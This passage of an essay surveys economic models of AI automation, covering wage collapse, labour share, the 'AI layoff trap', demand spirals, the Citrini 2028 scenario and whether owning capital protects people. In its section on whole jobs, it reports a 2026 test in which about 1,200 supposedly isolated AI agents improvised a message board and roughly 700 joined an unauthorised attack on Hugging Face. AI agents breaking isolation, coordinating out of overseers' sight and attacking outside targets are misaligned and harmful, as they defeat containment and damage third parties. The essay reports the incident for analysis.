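| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise by about 2% a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
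| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some never | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

After wages collapse in the two AGI scenarios, the economy grows by 18 percent a year. That rate follows from the model's settings, in which one unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, so it is not a forecast. The last scenario shows that a fall in wages does not prove people have become unnecessary. Workers there stop being scarce for several years, then become scarce again once saving has caught up.

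The reassuring scenario is fragile. Korinek and Suh added a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals, and gave it a tenth of all income. In the business-as-usual case, wages then peaked after about 10 years, and labour stopped being scarce after about 25. The fixed resource makes additional machines less and less worthwhile, so saving eventually fails to keep pace with automation. Automating research has the opposite effect, because new ideas make both people and machines more productive, and wages can rise again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh did not put both effects into one model, so their work does not show which would be stronger.

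They also considered workers who differ in the hardest task they can do. In that case, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more, while everyone else earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. The average wage could keep rising for a long time after most people's wages had collapsed.

A government could avoid the collapse in wages by holding automation back. In the baseline AGI scenario, a planner who wanted the fastest wage growth would let automation run freely until about year 14 and then slow it down. Wages would keep growing, but the country would eventually forgo almost all the output it could have had. While the policy lasted, it would also have to resist the pressure to adopt AI that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

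### What it costs to replace a person

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI is already possible and asks what happens as computing capacity grows without limit. He co-wrote the American robot study and sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand or become infinitely valuable for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy, growing food and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. He suggests that hospitality, the arts and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

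Restrepo proves that machines eventually take over all bottleneck work, because an economy cannot keep growing if something essential depends on a fixed number of people. They may never take over some supplementary work. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that most human work will survive because it is not important enough to replace. That is a fair account of a possibility Restrepo raises, but it gives workers less comfort than it seems to. He also shows that supplementary work can never pay more than the cost of automating it, since employers would otherwise automate it:

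highest possible wage = price of computing × amount of computing needed to do the person's work

Suppose a bookkeeper earns 30 an hour and has no better-paid work to move to. The computing that could do the same work costs 50 an hour, and its price halves every year.

| Year | Cost of computing per hour | Bookkeeper's hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.00 | 30.00 |
| 1 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| 2 | 12.50 | 12.50 |
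| 3 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

For about nine months, the technology's price falls fast without affecting the bookkeeper's wage. After that, the wage halves every year. A survey of bookkeepers' wages in month eight would show no effect from the technology.

The halving cannot go on forever, because in Restrepo's model the price of computing and the amount of it needed for each kind of work both settle above zero. If the cost of replacing the bookkeeper settles at 6.25, the bookkeeper's wage stays at 6.25 however rich the economy becomes.

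Restrepo also proves that total wages with AGI are at least as high as they were before it. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and earn more. But the proof compares AGI with an economy that has no computing at all. Today's workers already benefit from computers, so their wages could still fall. In Korinek and Suh's model, shown in the table above, the wage is 1.0 when machines do nothing and 1.0 again when they can do everything, so Restrepo's result holds even if the wage falls from 4.7 to 1.0. The result also covers only total wages, so some workers can lose a great deal while others gain.

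The guarantee fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. This is the case Kulveit and colleagues describe as absolute disempowerment. Restrepo replies that AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, total income from wages and land would still rise. That rise would benefit people who own land, but not necessarily people who rely on wages alone.

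Labour's share of income falls towards zero whatever happens to wages. If people's work is worth 100 and computers' work is worth 900, people receive 10 percent of income. If computers' work grows to 9,900, people still receive 100, but that is only 1 percent. They are no poorer, but the economy hardly depends on them. Restrepo observes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in a world with AGI their absence would make no noticeable difference. This is the loss of implicit influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, derived mathematically instead of argued in words.

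On Restrepo's figures, that state looks distant. He puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, citing a 2023 estimate, and the human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. All the world's computers would match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, and their capacity would have to double 17 to 23 times to match eight billion brains. But counting operations is a crude way to compare computers with people, because machines need far less computing than brains do for some kinds of work, most of all arithmetic.

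### Slow displacement and sudden jumps

The path to full automation could be smooth or abrupt, and Restrepo thinks this depends on whether firms are short of computing or of capable software. If AI systems can already do a job but computing is scarce, firms automate the work gradually as chips become available. Total wages rise throughout, though some workers' pay can fall for a time. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, they adopt each breakthrough at once. Workers whose last remaining task becomes automatable then take a sudden pay cut, because they have no other tasks to move to.

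Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, reach a similar division in *Organizing Intelligence* by looking at companies instead of tasks. They argue that an AI system competes with teams of people rather than individuals. In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm needs both skills and the weaker one holds it back, so either person alone has a competence of only 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 3 at both skills is better than either person alone but worse than the team.

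The model also includes coordination, meaning how well a firm's members work together as it grows. People coordinate badly in large groups because they forget things, misunderstand one another and have their own careers to think about. Copies of one AI system might do better. Imas and colleagues simulated improvements in AI's skill and in its coordination separately.

When AI already coordinates well and gradually gains skill, a mixed firm smoothly reduces the number of coders and writers it employs from 4.58 (the model allows fractions of a worker) to zero as the AI's scores rise from 3 to about 3.3. When AI already has the skill and gradually learns to coordinate, all twelve coders and writers in the economy keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale. Firms staffed only by AI then become cheaper than firms staffed by people, and all twelve lose their jobs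 at once.

The second result is a problem for anyone hoping to track AI's effects through employment figures, which would show no effect until the jump. Wages can give an earlier signal. In another simulation, AI that matches the average person working alone puts nobody out of work, but specialists' pay falls by 30 percent because AI firms drive down the price of what the specialists make. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

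### When the young can no longer save

Korinek and Suh treat the whole population as one household that earns and saves from both wages and profits, so automation always leaves it with money to invest. In *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), young people instead work and save, and old people live on their savings. Better machines can then enrich people who are already old when the machines arrive but leave later generations poorer, because the young earn less and so save less.

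A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose output is 100 and the young receive 60 of it in wages. They save a quarter of their wages, and these savings of 15 become the next generation's capital. Better machines then raise output to 110 but cut the labour share to 45 percent. From then on, a 1 percent fall in capital lowers output by 0.55 percent.

| | Capital | Output | Wages | Saved for the next generation |
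|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15.0 | 100 | 60 | 15.0 |
| First generation | 15.0 | 110 | 50 | 12.4 |
| Second generation | 12.4 | 99 | 45 | 11.1 |
| Third generation | 11.1 | 93 | 42 | 10.5 |
| Eventually | 9.8 | 87 | 39 | 9.8 |

People who are old when the machines are introduced gain, because their income rises from 40 to about 60 and they spend it. Everyone born later is poorer. Kotlikoff objects in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* that the task models of Acemoglu and Restrepo leave out this transfer from future generations to the present one. He also doubts that many people can invent the new tasks on which those models rely.

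The outcome depends on whether owners save. In Allen's account of industrial Britain, owners' saving raised workers' pay after a long delay. If the old in the example had saved and left their children even a modest part of their gains, capital would have grown. A government could also tax the gains and invest them for the young. The mechanism is most convincing where owners spend their profits, but the richest owners of AI companies are currently investing on an enormous scale.

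*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* also has separate generations but reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, better AI raises wages, and lowers them only if firms can substitute AI for labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates come from past technologies, and AGI is by definition a much closer substitute for people than any of them.

### Why people might stay scarce

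*A.I. and Our Economic Future* allows that machines might one day do every task but argues that weak links, the tasks machines can't yet do, will slow the economic effect. People have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Suppose a project has ten steps that each take an hour. If a computer makes nine of them instant, the project still takes an hour because of the last step, and the person doing that step becomes very valuable. Output rises only tenfold, however fast the computer is.

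This explains why change may be slow at first and may speed up at the end. Automating the ninth step doubles output by cutting the time from two hours to one, while automating the first step saves only a tenth of the time. Removing the last bottleneck therefore brings the largest gain, so firms have a strong incentive to automate the remaining human steps, which protect workers only until machines can do them.

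*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as AI improves, the economy is increasingly limited by people's ability to check what AI systems have done. If firms let AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, work without enough oversight, the agents produce things that look useful but are not, which reduces the economy's real wealth. People who can check the work would stay in demand. But competing firms have a reason to skip the checking when others bear part of the damage, so human judgement could be needed without anyone paying for it.

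*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical bottlenecks to Restrepo's model and argues that people could keep some physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that some things that are easy for people, such as moving around a cluttered room, are hard for machines. If computing stays limited, people keep such work because automating it costs too much. If computing grows without limit, they keep it only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price. The disagreement with Restrepo is therefore about one assumption, since he defines AGI so that no such task exists.

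Comparative advantage is the most common reason economists give for expecting people to keep working. Suppose one chip can write 100 product descriptions or 10 staff rotas in an hour, and a person can write only one of either in the same time. The chip is better at both, but an hour of the person's work saves a hundredth of a chip-hour on descriptions and a tenth on rotas. An employer with too few chips to do all the work will therefore pay the person to write rotas. Some work is worth giving to people as long as chips are scarce.

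This argument guarantees that people will have work, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. If a chip-hour costs $100, the rota-writer can earn up to $10 an hour. If it costs $5, the limit is 50 cents. The principle also may not leave whole fields of work to humans. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, it produces both goods and sets their relative price. The AI economy would be the larger partner.

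People may prefer other people for some services. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. They find that enough of it could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. Restrepo is sceptical. He doubts that many patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI one knew them perfectly, never tired and was always available.

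The labour share in such an economy would depend on how strongly people prefer human service. If people always spent a fifth of their income on services that only a person could give, the labour share could never fall below 20 percent, and the price of those services would rise with income. The services would then be bottleneck work under Restrepo's own definition. If people only somewhat preferred human service, they would buy most of it from machines once the machines were cheap enough. Nobody yet knows which case describes people better, because most customers have not had to choose between a person and a machine that does the job equally well.

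### Forecasts for the next few years

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu made a much more modest forecast, that AI would raise productivity by about 0.66 percent in total over ten years. He got this figure by multiplying the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over in that time, about 4.6 percent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14.4 percent.

The official figures are so far consistent with his forecast. Output per hour in American businesses is still growing more slowly than the roughly 3 percent a year of 1947 to 1973 that Baker (2026) cites in *On the Money*. But the figures cannot confirm the forecast, because a gain of 0.66 percent over ten years is too small to see in annual data. The forecast's weak point is its assumption that AI could profitably do 4.6 percent of tasks, which rests on estimates of what AI could do in 2023. If the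 share were 30 percent, with the same average saving, the gain would be over 4 percent.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, gives a range of outcomes for the years to 2030. In its model, AI takes over cognitive work and displaced workers search for jobs elsewhere.

| Scenario to 2030 | Growth and output | Workers |
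|---|---|---|
| Modest | AI adds less than half a point to growth | Unemployment up by a tenth of a point |
| Substantial | GDP up by 8% | Cognitive employment down by 4% |
| Extreme | GDP growth reaches 15% a year | Labour share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

The typical answers in a survey of American adults matched the substantial scenario. Even in the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, which is far from full automation. Total pay could still hold up, since a little over two years of growth at 15 percent a year would make up for a fall in the labour share from 60 to 45 percent, but relative disempowerment would already be well under way.

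Baker doubts that AI will raise productivity much, and argues that faster growth need not hurt workers. From 1947 to 1973, growth brought most Americans large wage gains, which he credits to institutions that promoted equality. This period is good evidence that institutions matter but weaker evidence about AGI, because every firm that grew in those years needed more people. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) is also hopeful, but only if AI vastly outperforms the people it replaces, since automation hurts workers most when it displaces them with little gain in productivity.

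### Can AI do a whole job?

All the results about full automation assume that machines can do complete jobs, not just the parts that suit them. An early direct test was the Remote Labor Index of October 2025, which gave AI agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as product design and video animation. The best agent completed 2.5 percent of them to a standard that a paying client would accept. AI companies have released much stronger systems since then, so the figure is probably higher today.

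Imas and colleagues think poor coordination explains why AI has not changed the economy more. They cite research from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks because the agents misunderstood one another, lost information when handing over work or failed to check the work. On planning tasks that had to be done in order, adding more agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 percent. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs came from agents working together, and that the rest came from single agents working on a problem for longer.

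Brown's estimate could support either side of the argument. If one agent can increasingly complete a long project alone, poor teamwork matters less, and AI could replace whole jobs without ever forming good teams. Agents may also be able to organise themselves when nobody wants them to. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged some 70,000 messages on a board they had improvised, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure because the agents were acting on false beliefs about their test instead of doing their work, but it was still a large joint operation.

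Some employers say they already need far fewer people. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Dorsey cut the staff of his payments company, Block, from 10,000 to under 6,000 in early 2026 because AI tools meant it needed fewer workers. Such statements are weak evidence, and even if Dorsey is right, Block still needs thousands of people whose jobs it has not automated. Imas and colleagues describe the present labour market as one with leaner start-ups, fewer layers of management and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. These managers direct work across teams, which AI still does badly.

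Physical work is further from full automation, and robots will probably spread more slowly than software. A company can copy an AI system in seconds, but somebody has to build, deliver and maintain each robot. In Korinek and Suh's terms, the pace depends on saving as well as technical ability, because a country must build up a stock of robots before they can replace many people. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios to 2030 cover the automation of cognitive work, so we can learn little from even their extreme case about nurses, electricians or cleaners. These workers are still exposed to the effects, because displaced office workers can compete for their jobs.

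In 2026 economists issued a statement titled *We Must Act Now*. The models support acting early regardless of when AGI arrives, because wages and employment may give little warning before they collapse. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, wages are still rising a few years before the collapse. The bookkeeper's pay holds steady for nine months while the cost of a replacement falls by two fifths, and the coders and writers in Imas and colleagues' second simulation stay fully employed until they suddenly lose their jobs. A government that waited for wages or employment to fall would act after workers had lost much of their bargaining power. It could learn more by tracking the price and reliability of AI systems at doing complete jobs.

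## Models in which layoffs shrink the demand for what firms sell

Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces them with AI reduces other firms' sales. Economists call this a demand externality, because much of the cost falls on firms that had no say in the decision, and the firm making the cut has no reason to take that cost into account. Two papers from March 2026 model this effect. A few weeks earlier, a fictional account of the same process had unsettled Wall Street.

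### Ten firms and one layoff

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask why firms would keep cutting jobs when they can all see their customers losing their wages. Suppose ten equal firms sell to the same people. One of them replaces a worker who earned 100 with an AI system that costs 70, saving 30. The worker finds odd jobs that pay 20, so their income falls by 80. Workers spend three quarters of their income on the ten firms' products, so the firms' combined sales fall by 60.

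The ten firms share the market equally, so the one that laid off a worker loses only 6 of those sales. It saved 30, so it is 24 better off. The other nine lose 54 between them, which leaves the ten firms together 30 worse off. The table shows how one firm's result depends on how many of the others also lay off a worker.

| Other firms that lay off a worker | Result if this firm keeps its worker | Result if it lays the worker off |
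|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +24 |
| 5 | −30 | −6 |
| 9 | −54 | −30 |

Whatever the other firms do, the layoff leaves the firm 24 better off than keeping the worker would. All ten firms therefore cut a job, and each ends up 30 worse off than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if every firm predicts the outcome, each still does better by cutting a job.

Whether a layoff is profitable depends on the number of firms. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of 60 and keep the worker. With two firms, each would lose 30 in sales, which equals the saving from the layoff. With three or more, the firm's share of the loss is smaller than the saving, so the layoff is profitable. Competition, which economists usually expect to benefit customers, here leads firms to ignore more of the spending their layoffs destroy.

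### Where the sector would stop and where firms stop

The example is extreme because each layoff costs the firms more in sales than it saves. In the main version of the model, some automation benefits owners, but firms automate too much. Each further task is harder to hand over to AI than the last, so a firm stops when automating the next one would no longer be profitable.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' illustrative case, AI costs 30 where a worker costs 100, displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income in the sector. Automating a task therefore saves a firm 70 and reduces spending in the sector by 35. Suppose that the cost of fitting AI into a firm's work rises steadily from 0 for the first task to 100 for the last. With seven firms, each loses 5 of the 35 in sales, so each automates until fitting AI into the next task would cost 65,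 which happens at 65 percent of its work. If the seven decided together, they would count the full loss of 35 and stop at 35 percent.

By continuing to automate until they reach 65 percent, the firms lose almost three quarters of the profit that AI could have brought them. Workers lose about 46 percent of their income instead of 25 percent. With a very large number of firms, automation would reach 70 percent and owners would gain nothing from it.

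These results come from a simple model with one sector, one period, identical firms and fixed wages, in which owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions. Better AI increases excess automation because each firm hopes to win customers from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when all firms automate. Falling wages reduce excess automation because firms save less by replacing cheaper workers, but lower wages also leave the remaining workers with less to spend.

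The basic version of the model overstates losses because it does not count the gain to customers whose income comes from outside the sector. Each firm always makes and sells the same quantity, so weaker spending only lowers prices, and these customers get the same goods for less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede a similar point about better AI, which lets each dollar buy more. Their finding that everybody loses therefore applies to the money incomes of the sector's own workers and owners.

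The trap for owners also depends on what AI costs. If AI were nearly free and easy to install, replacing a worker would save the full 100, and the firms could not lose more than 100 in sales. Owners as a group would gain by replacing everyone. Only workers would lose, and cooperation among firms would not protect them.

### Remedies that do and don't change a firm's decision

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test whether each of six remedies would bring automation down to the level that firms would choose if they decided together.

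| Remedy | Does it work in the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on each automated task | Yes | A tax of 54 charges the firm for the sales that its rivals lose |
| Retraining | Partly | Displaced workers earn more in new jobs, so sales fall less |
| Shares in profits for workers | Partly | Workers spend some of the profits, but less than the layoffs removed |
| Universal basic income | No | Everyone gets the same payment, so a layoff still costs the firm only 6 |
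| Tax on profits | No | A 50 percent tax cuts the gain from 24 to 12, and the layoff still pays |
| Agreement among firms | No | Each firm gains by breaking it, and rivals cannot easily check |

Firms would not share profits voluntarily either, because a firm that gives its workers a dollar gets back only a tenth of whatever they spend in the sector. Retraining could in principle move displaced workers into better-paid jobs. Each layoff would then raise other firms' sales, and firms would automate too little. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that displaced workers have mostly suffered large and lasting losses in the past.

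Basic income fails only as a way of changing what firms do. The two economists say it would still support people who had lost their jobs, and that payments made only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, would reduce the excess.

To levy the automation tax, a government would have to find out how many tasks each firm had automated, and firms could move the work abroad if only one country taxed it. The tax also corrects only the part of automation that harms owners. With seven firms, the right tax would still leave workers with a quarter less income. Somebody worried about gradual disempowerment would want a higher tax than one chosen to maximise profits. The model allows for this, since the best rate of automation falls as a planner gives more weight to workers.

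### From a trap to a spiral

Firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* decide once, and a rival's layoffs don't change what they choose. Xupeng Chen of New York University adds a loop that runs over time in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*. Firms replace workers, and wage income falls. Households buy less, so firms sell less than they expected. To protect their margins, firms then adopt AI faster. In simplified form, Chen's equation is

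change in labour share = new tasks − displacement by AI − β × shortfall in sales

where β measures how strongly disappointing sales push firms towards more AI. If new tasks appear fast enough, the labour share holds up. If they fall somewhat behind, it declines and then settles at a lower level. If AI improves too fast, the loop takes over and the labour share heads for zero unless a government intervenes.

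The loop depends on β, which nobody has measured. Chen chose a value of 0.3 to match how fast the labour share fell in past episodes of automation. Weak sales plausibly make managers look harder for savings, but they also leave less money for new systems. The exact point at which the spiral begins is also doubtful, because lost sales steady the economy in the printed proof's stability formula, whereas the argument requires them to destabilise it.

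High earners matter in the model because they do much of the spending. The richest fifth of Americans account for 47 to 65 percent of consumption, depending on the survey, and many of them do office work that AI can do. Chen calculates that a 10 percent fall in their income would cut total consumption by 4.7 to 6.5 percent, compared with a 5 percent fall in the recession of 2007 to 2009. High earners also have large mortgages. In Chen's model of default, a borrower whose income is one and a half times the debt payments has about a 2 percent chance of defaulting. That chance rises to 18 percent after a permanent 20 percent loss of income and to 40 percent after a 30 percent loss.

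This probably overstates the effect on consumption, because the calculation assumes that high earners cut their spending in proportion to their lost income. Many of them have savings they could draw on. High earners also own most of the shares, so some households that lose salaries would gain from higher profits.

Chen runs three main scenarios with no policy response, in which AI capability grows by 5, 20 or 40 percent a year. At 5 percent, the labour share declines slowly, much as it has in recent decades. At 20 percent, consumption falls by 5 to 12 percent over ten years, and at 40 percent by 15 to 30 percent. Total output might still rise in the two faster scenarios, because machines would produce more. Tripling the rate at which new tasks appear makes the decline in the 20 percent scenario much milder.

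The results depend heavily on what share of their income owners spend. Chen assumes that workers spend 85 percent of their income and owners 15 percent, but acknowledges estimates of 30 to 40 percent for owners. If output is 100 and the labour share falls from 56 to 46 percent, consumption falls by 13 percent on Chen's assumption. If owners spend 35 percent, it falls by 8 percent.

Chen presents the exercise as a stress test, like those regulators run on banks, rather than a forecast. In 2,000 simulations with randomly varied settings, the typical outcome was benign, with new tasks absorbing the displaced workers. About 14 percent ended with a demand shortfall of more than 30 percent. Chen compares this figure with the chance of a major financial crisis in any decade, but it depends on the ranges from which Chen drew the settings, so it is not a real-world probability.

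### A memo from June 2028

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with the investor Alap Shah. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028, in which American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its peak in October 2026. In the preface, which OODA Loop reprinted, Citrini and Shah call it "a scenario, not a prediction".

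The story follows the same loop as Chen's model. Companies lay off office workers, their profits and share prices rise, and they spend the savings on more AI. Former professionals take worse jobs and spend less, and companies that depend on that spending buy AI to protect their own margins. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop with "no natural brake". Citrini and Shah use the name "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches households as income they can spend. The crisis then spreads to mortgages and to loans that investment funds have made to software companies.

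Share prices fell the next day. Jaupi's *Credit Card Stocks Fall After Citrini AI Report* reports losses of 4.4 percent for Visa, 6.3 percent for Mastercard and 7.9 percent for American Express. TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* reports that the delivery company DoorDash and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone lost more than 8 percent, and that only 27 percent of stocks rose. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called the fall possibly the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction".

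The fall shows that investors were nervous, but it is weak evidence that they believed in the spiral. FXStreet's *Citrini’s AI doom report sees software, payment stocks tumble* (2026) attributes only part of the sell-off to the essay. Citrini and Shah had also predicted that AI agents would let shoppers avoid the fees of card companies and other middlemen, which could lose those companies business even if nobody lost a job.

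### Who else could buy the output

Critics of the scenario mostly argue that somebody else would spend the money. Within days of the sell-off, the trading firm Citadel Securities replied with *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). Its main argument is that if measured output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too, because national accounts count everything produced as bought by somebody. Owners can spend their profits, invest them or pay tax on them.

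When the AI system replaces a worker in the ten-firm example, 30 of the 100 that used to be a wage goes to the firm's owners and 70 goes to the AI supplier. The ten firms may well sell less, but demand in the economy as a whole falls only if the people who now receive the money spend or invest less of it than the worker did. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found that owners' spending reduces the excess automation but doesn't usually eliminate it. In their illustrative case, though, owners would have to spend only half of the saving within the sector to remove the externality, the same fraction that workers spend there. In the ten-firm example, they would have to spend twice the saving, which is impossible.

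Layoffs in each industry also take customers from all the others, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a model of one sector understates the problem. But such a model also leaves out what owners and AI suppliers buy in other sectors. Whether the whole economy runs short of demand depends on which effect is larger.

Citadel's accounting argument is correct, but it doesn't show that ordinary people would be safe. Total demand could grow even as workers' spending fell, if investment more than replaced that spending.

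| Output bought by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 55 | 40 |
| Owners | 15 | 20 |
| Firms investing in chips, buildings and equipment | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 120 |

In the second column, output has grown by a fifth and all of it is sold, but workers buy 27 percent less. This is roughly what Citrini and Shah mean by Ghost GDP, where measured output rises while households struggle. For the gradual disempowerment argument, this is the more worrying outcome, because a recession would give owners and politicians a reason to restore workers' incomes. They have less reason to do so when other customers buy the output.

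It is less clear how long investment could fill the gap. Firms build data centres because they expect to sell something, and those sales eventually depend on customers with money, who could be other firms, governments or rich households. The objection has some support for now. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, credits strong AI-related investment with helping global growth withstand higher tariffs before the Middle East conflict of early 2026. Some of that spending may have displaced other investment, as Krugman argues. Benzell and colleagues worry that owners will spend too much, consuming their gains and saving too little for the next generation.

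Falling prices are another possible remedy. If AI makes goods cheaper to produce and firms compete, wages buy more. Chen accepts that this could prevent the crisis but gives reasons why it might not. Dominant firms can keep the savings as profit, and people spend much of their money on housing, health care and education, where AI may cut costs less. Debts also don't shrink when prices fall. Suppose a worker earns 1,000, pays 300 on a mortgage and spends the other 700. If pay and prices both fall by 10 percent, the worker has 600 left after the mortgage. That buys what about 667 did before, which is about 5 percent less than the original 700.

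A central bank can respond to weak demand by cutting interest rates. Readers discussing *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* online asked why the Federal Reserve couldn't also create money and pay it out to households. One replied that the IRS already has payment details for much of the population and made similar payments during the pandemic, so the difficulty would be political. Chen thinks rate cuts would help but not be enough, because they don't restore wages. Cheaper credit might even help firms buy more AI, in which case total demand could recover without the jobs coming back.

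The speed of the policy response therefore matters. Chen estimates that interest rates and existing unemployment benefits can respond within about six months, new transfer programmes within one to three years, and retraining within three to ten. In the 20 percent scenario, transfers worth 10 percent of output that begin after six months keep the labour share above 40 percent. Citadel Securities expects democratic governments to act, which is reasonable if unemployment rises quickly and visibly, but less so if workers' spending shrinks slowly while output grows.

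Citadel Securities also doubts that firms could replace office workers quickly enough to start a spiral. If all firms tried at once, the price of computing would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off. These are good reasons to expect a slower process than the one in the memo, but they are less reassuring about later decades.

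### Evidence so far

The best evidence that layoffs reduce other firms' sales comes from American towns exposed to competition from Chinese imports, where local spending fell and employers such as builders lost business. The effect may differ across a whole economy, because money that leaves a town may be spent elsewhere and a town cannot set its own interest rates.

Long periods of weak wages have not usually led to a lasting shortage of buyers. During Engels' pause in industrial Britain, owners invested much of their profits. Allen thinks Britain and the United States entered another such pause in the early 1970s, as he told the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong (reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). If he is right, half a century of lagging wages has included recessions but no downward spiral. Both periods differ from Chen's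 faster scenarios, in which the labour share falls much further within ten years.

Chen's data show conditions that existed before generative AI. The velocity of money, the number of times a year each dollar is spent on output, fell by 36 percent between 1997 and 2025. This fits the theory that income has moved to people who spend less, but velocity also falls when a central bank creates a lot of money. Wages grew more slowly in AI-exposed occupations between 2019 and 2023, but they had already done so between 2015 and 2019, and the further slowdown was not statistically significant.

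Nobody has yet observed the mechanism operating through AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement has not reached the necessary scale, and they describe their result as a "structural vulnerability" rather than a current crisis. American unemployment has fallen slightly since Citadel Securities replied to the memo. Corporate profits are at a record high, whereas the trap should eventually reduce them.

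Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be the clearest sign of the trap, because cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would look for it first in industries with many competing firms and capable AI, such as customer support and software services. They also suggest the back offices of banks, because regulators already require banks to report much of the information researchers would need.

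## British landowners after industrialisation, and whether owning capital would protect people

If AI takes over all paid work, the income that workers lose will go to whoever owns the machines. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, bases the main objection to the economic argument on this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If wages disappeared, all income would come from capital, and people would receive all of it because they, not machines, own companies, land and shares. Davidson therefore doubts that humanity as a whole would lose its economic influence.

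Davidson expects most people to lose their power, because only a small fraction own much capital and those owners would end up with nearly all the economic power. He accepts that everybody could lose power even if engineers had solved alignment, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Extreme concentration and a loss of power by everybody might feel much the same to somebody with neither a job nor shares. But if a few owners still controlled the economy, they could decide to share it, and other people could press them to.

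### Savings, pensions and the king's customs

In an online reply to Davidson, Kulveit summarised the objection as the claim that either "everyone owns index funds" (funds that hold shares in every company on a list) or the state taxes AI. He doubted that people could keep a steady share of an economy while technology was transforming it. Property rights also exist only because a state enforces them, so people who live on capital income depend heavily on the state.

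Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than people do now. Someone replying for Kulveit gave a good answer. A worker who loses her savings can go on earning, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. A worker's main asset is her ability to work, which a government cannot easily seize.

Kulveit also argued that people can own something in name without controlling it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. Kings then had a lot of say over the duties and could spend the money, but today's king has neither power. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose this power gradually. Parliament's side executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave way peacefully because they knew what could happen if they refused. The objection is fair. The British aristocracy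 is a better test than the monarchy because aristocrats lost their dominance with much less violence.

### Two readings of the aristocracy's decline

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whose essay Kulveit recommends, compares humanity's position with that of British landowners on the eve of industrialisation, who owned almost all the capital and controlled politics. Factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, which landowners seemed best placed to provide. Yet within 100 to 200 years they were a minor force. Millidge thinks this happened mainly because the kind of capital that mattered changed. Land paid a modest, predictable return, while factories could pay far more and grow much further, so industrialists who started with little overtook the landowners. He expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, and thinks that people who own today's assets may be slow to move into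 them.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, accepts the comparison but finds it reassuring. Aristocrats lost power as a class, but the economy was growing, so individual aristocrats did not have to become poorer, and most other people gained. He thinks people could likewise live well on their property while AI systems came to control most of the economy. He adds that AI systems may have interests that deserve weight, as the commoners' interests did.

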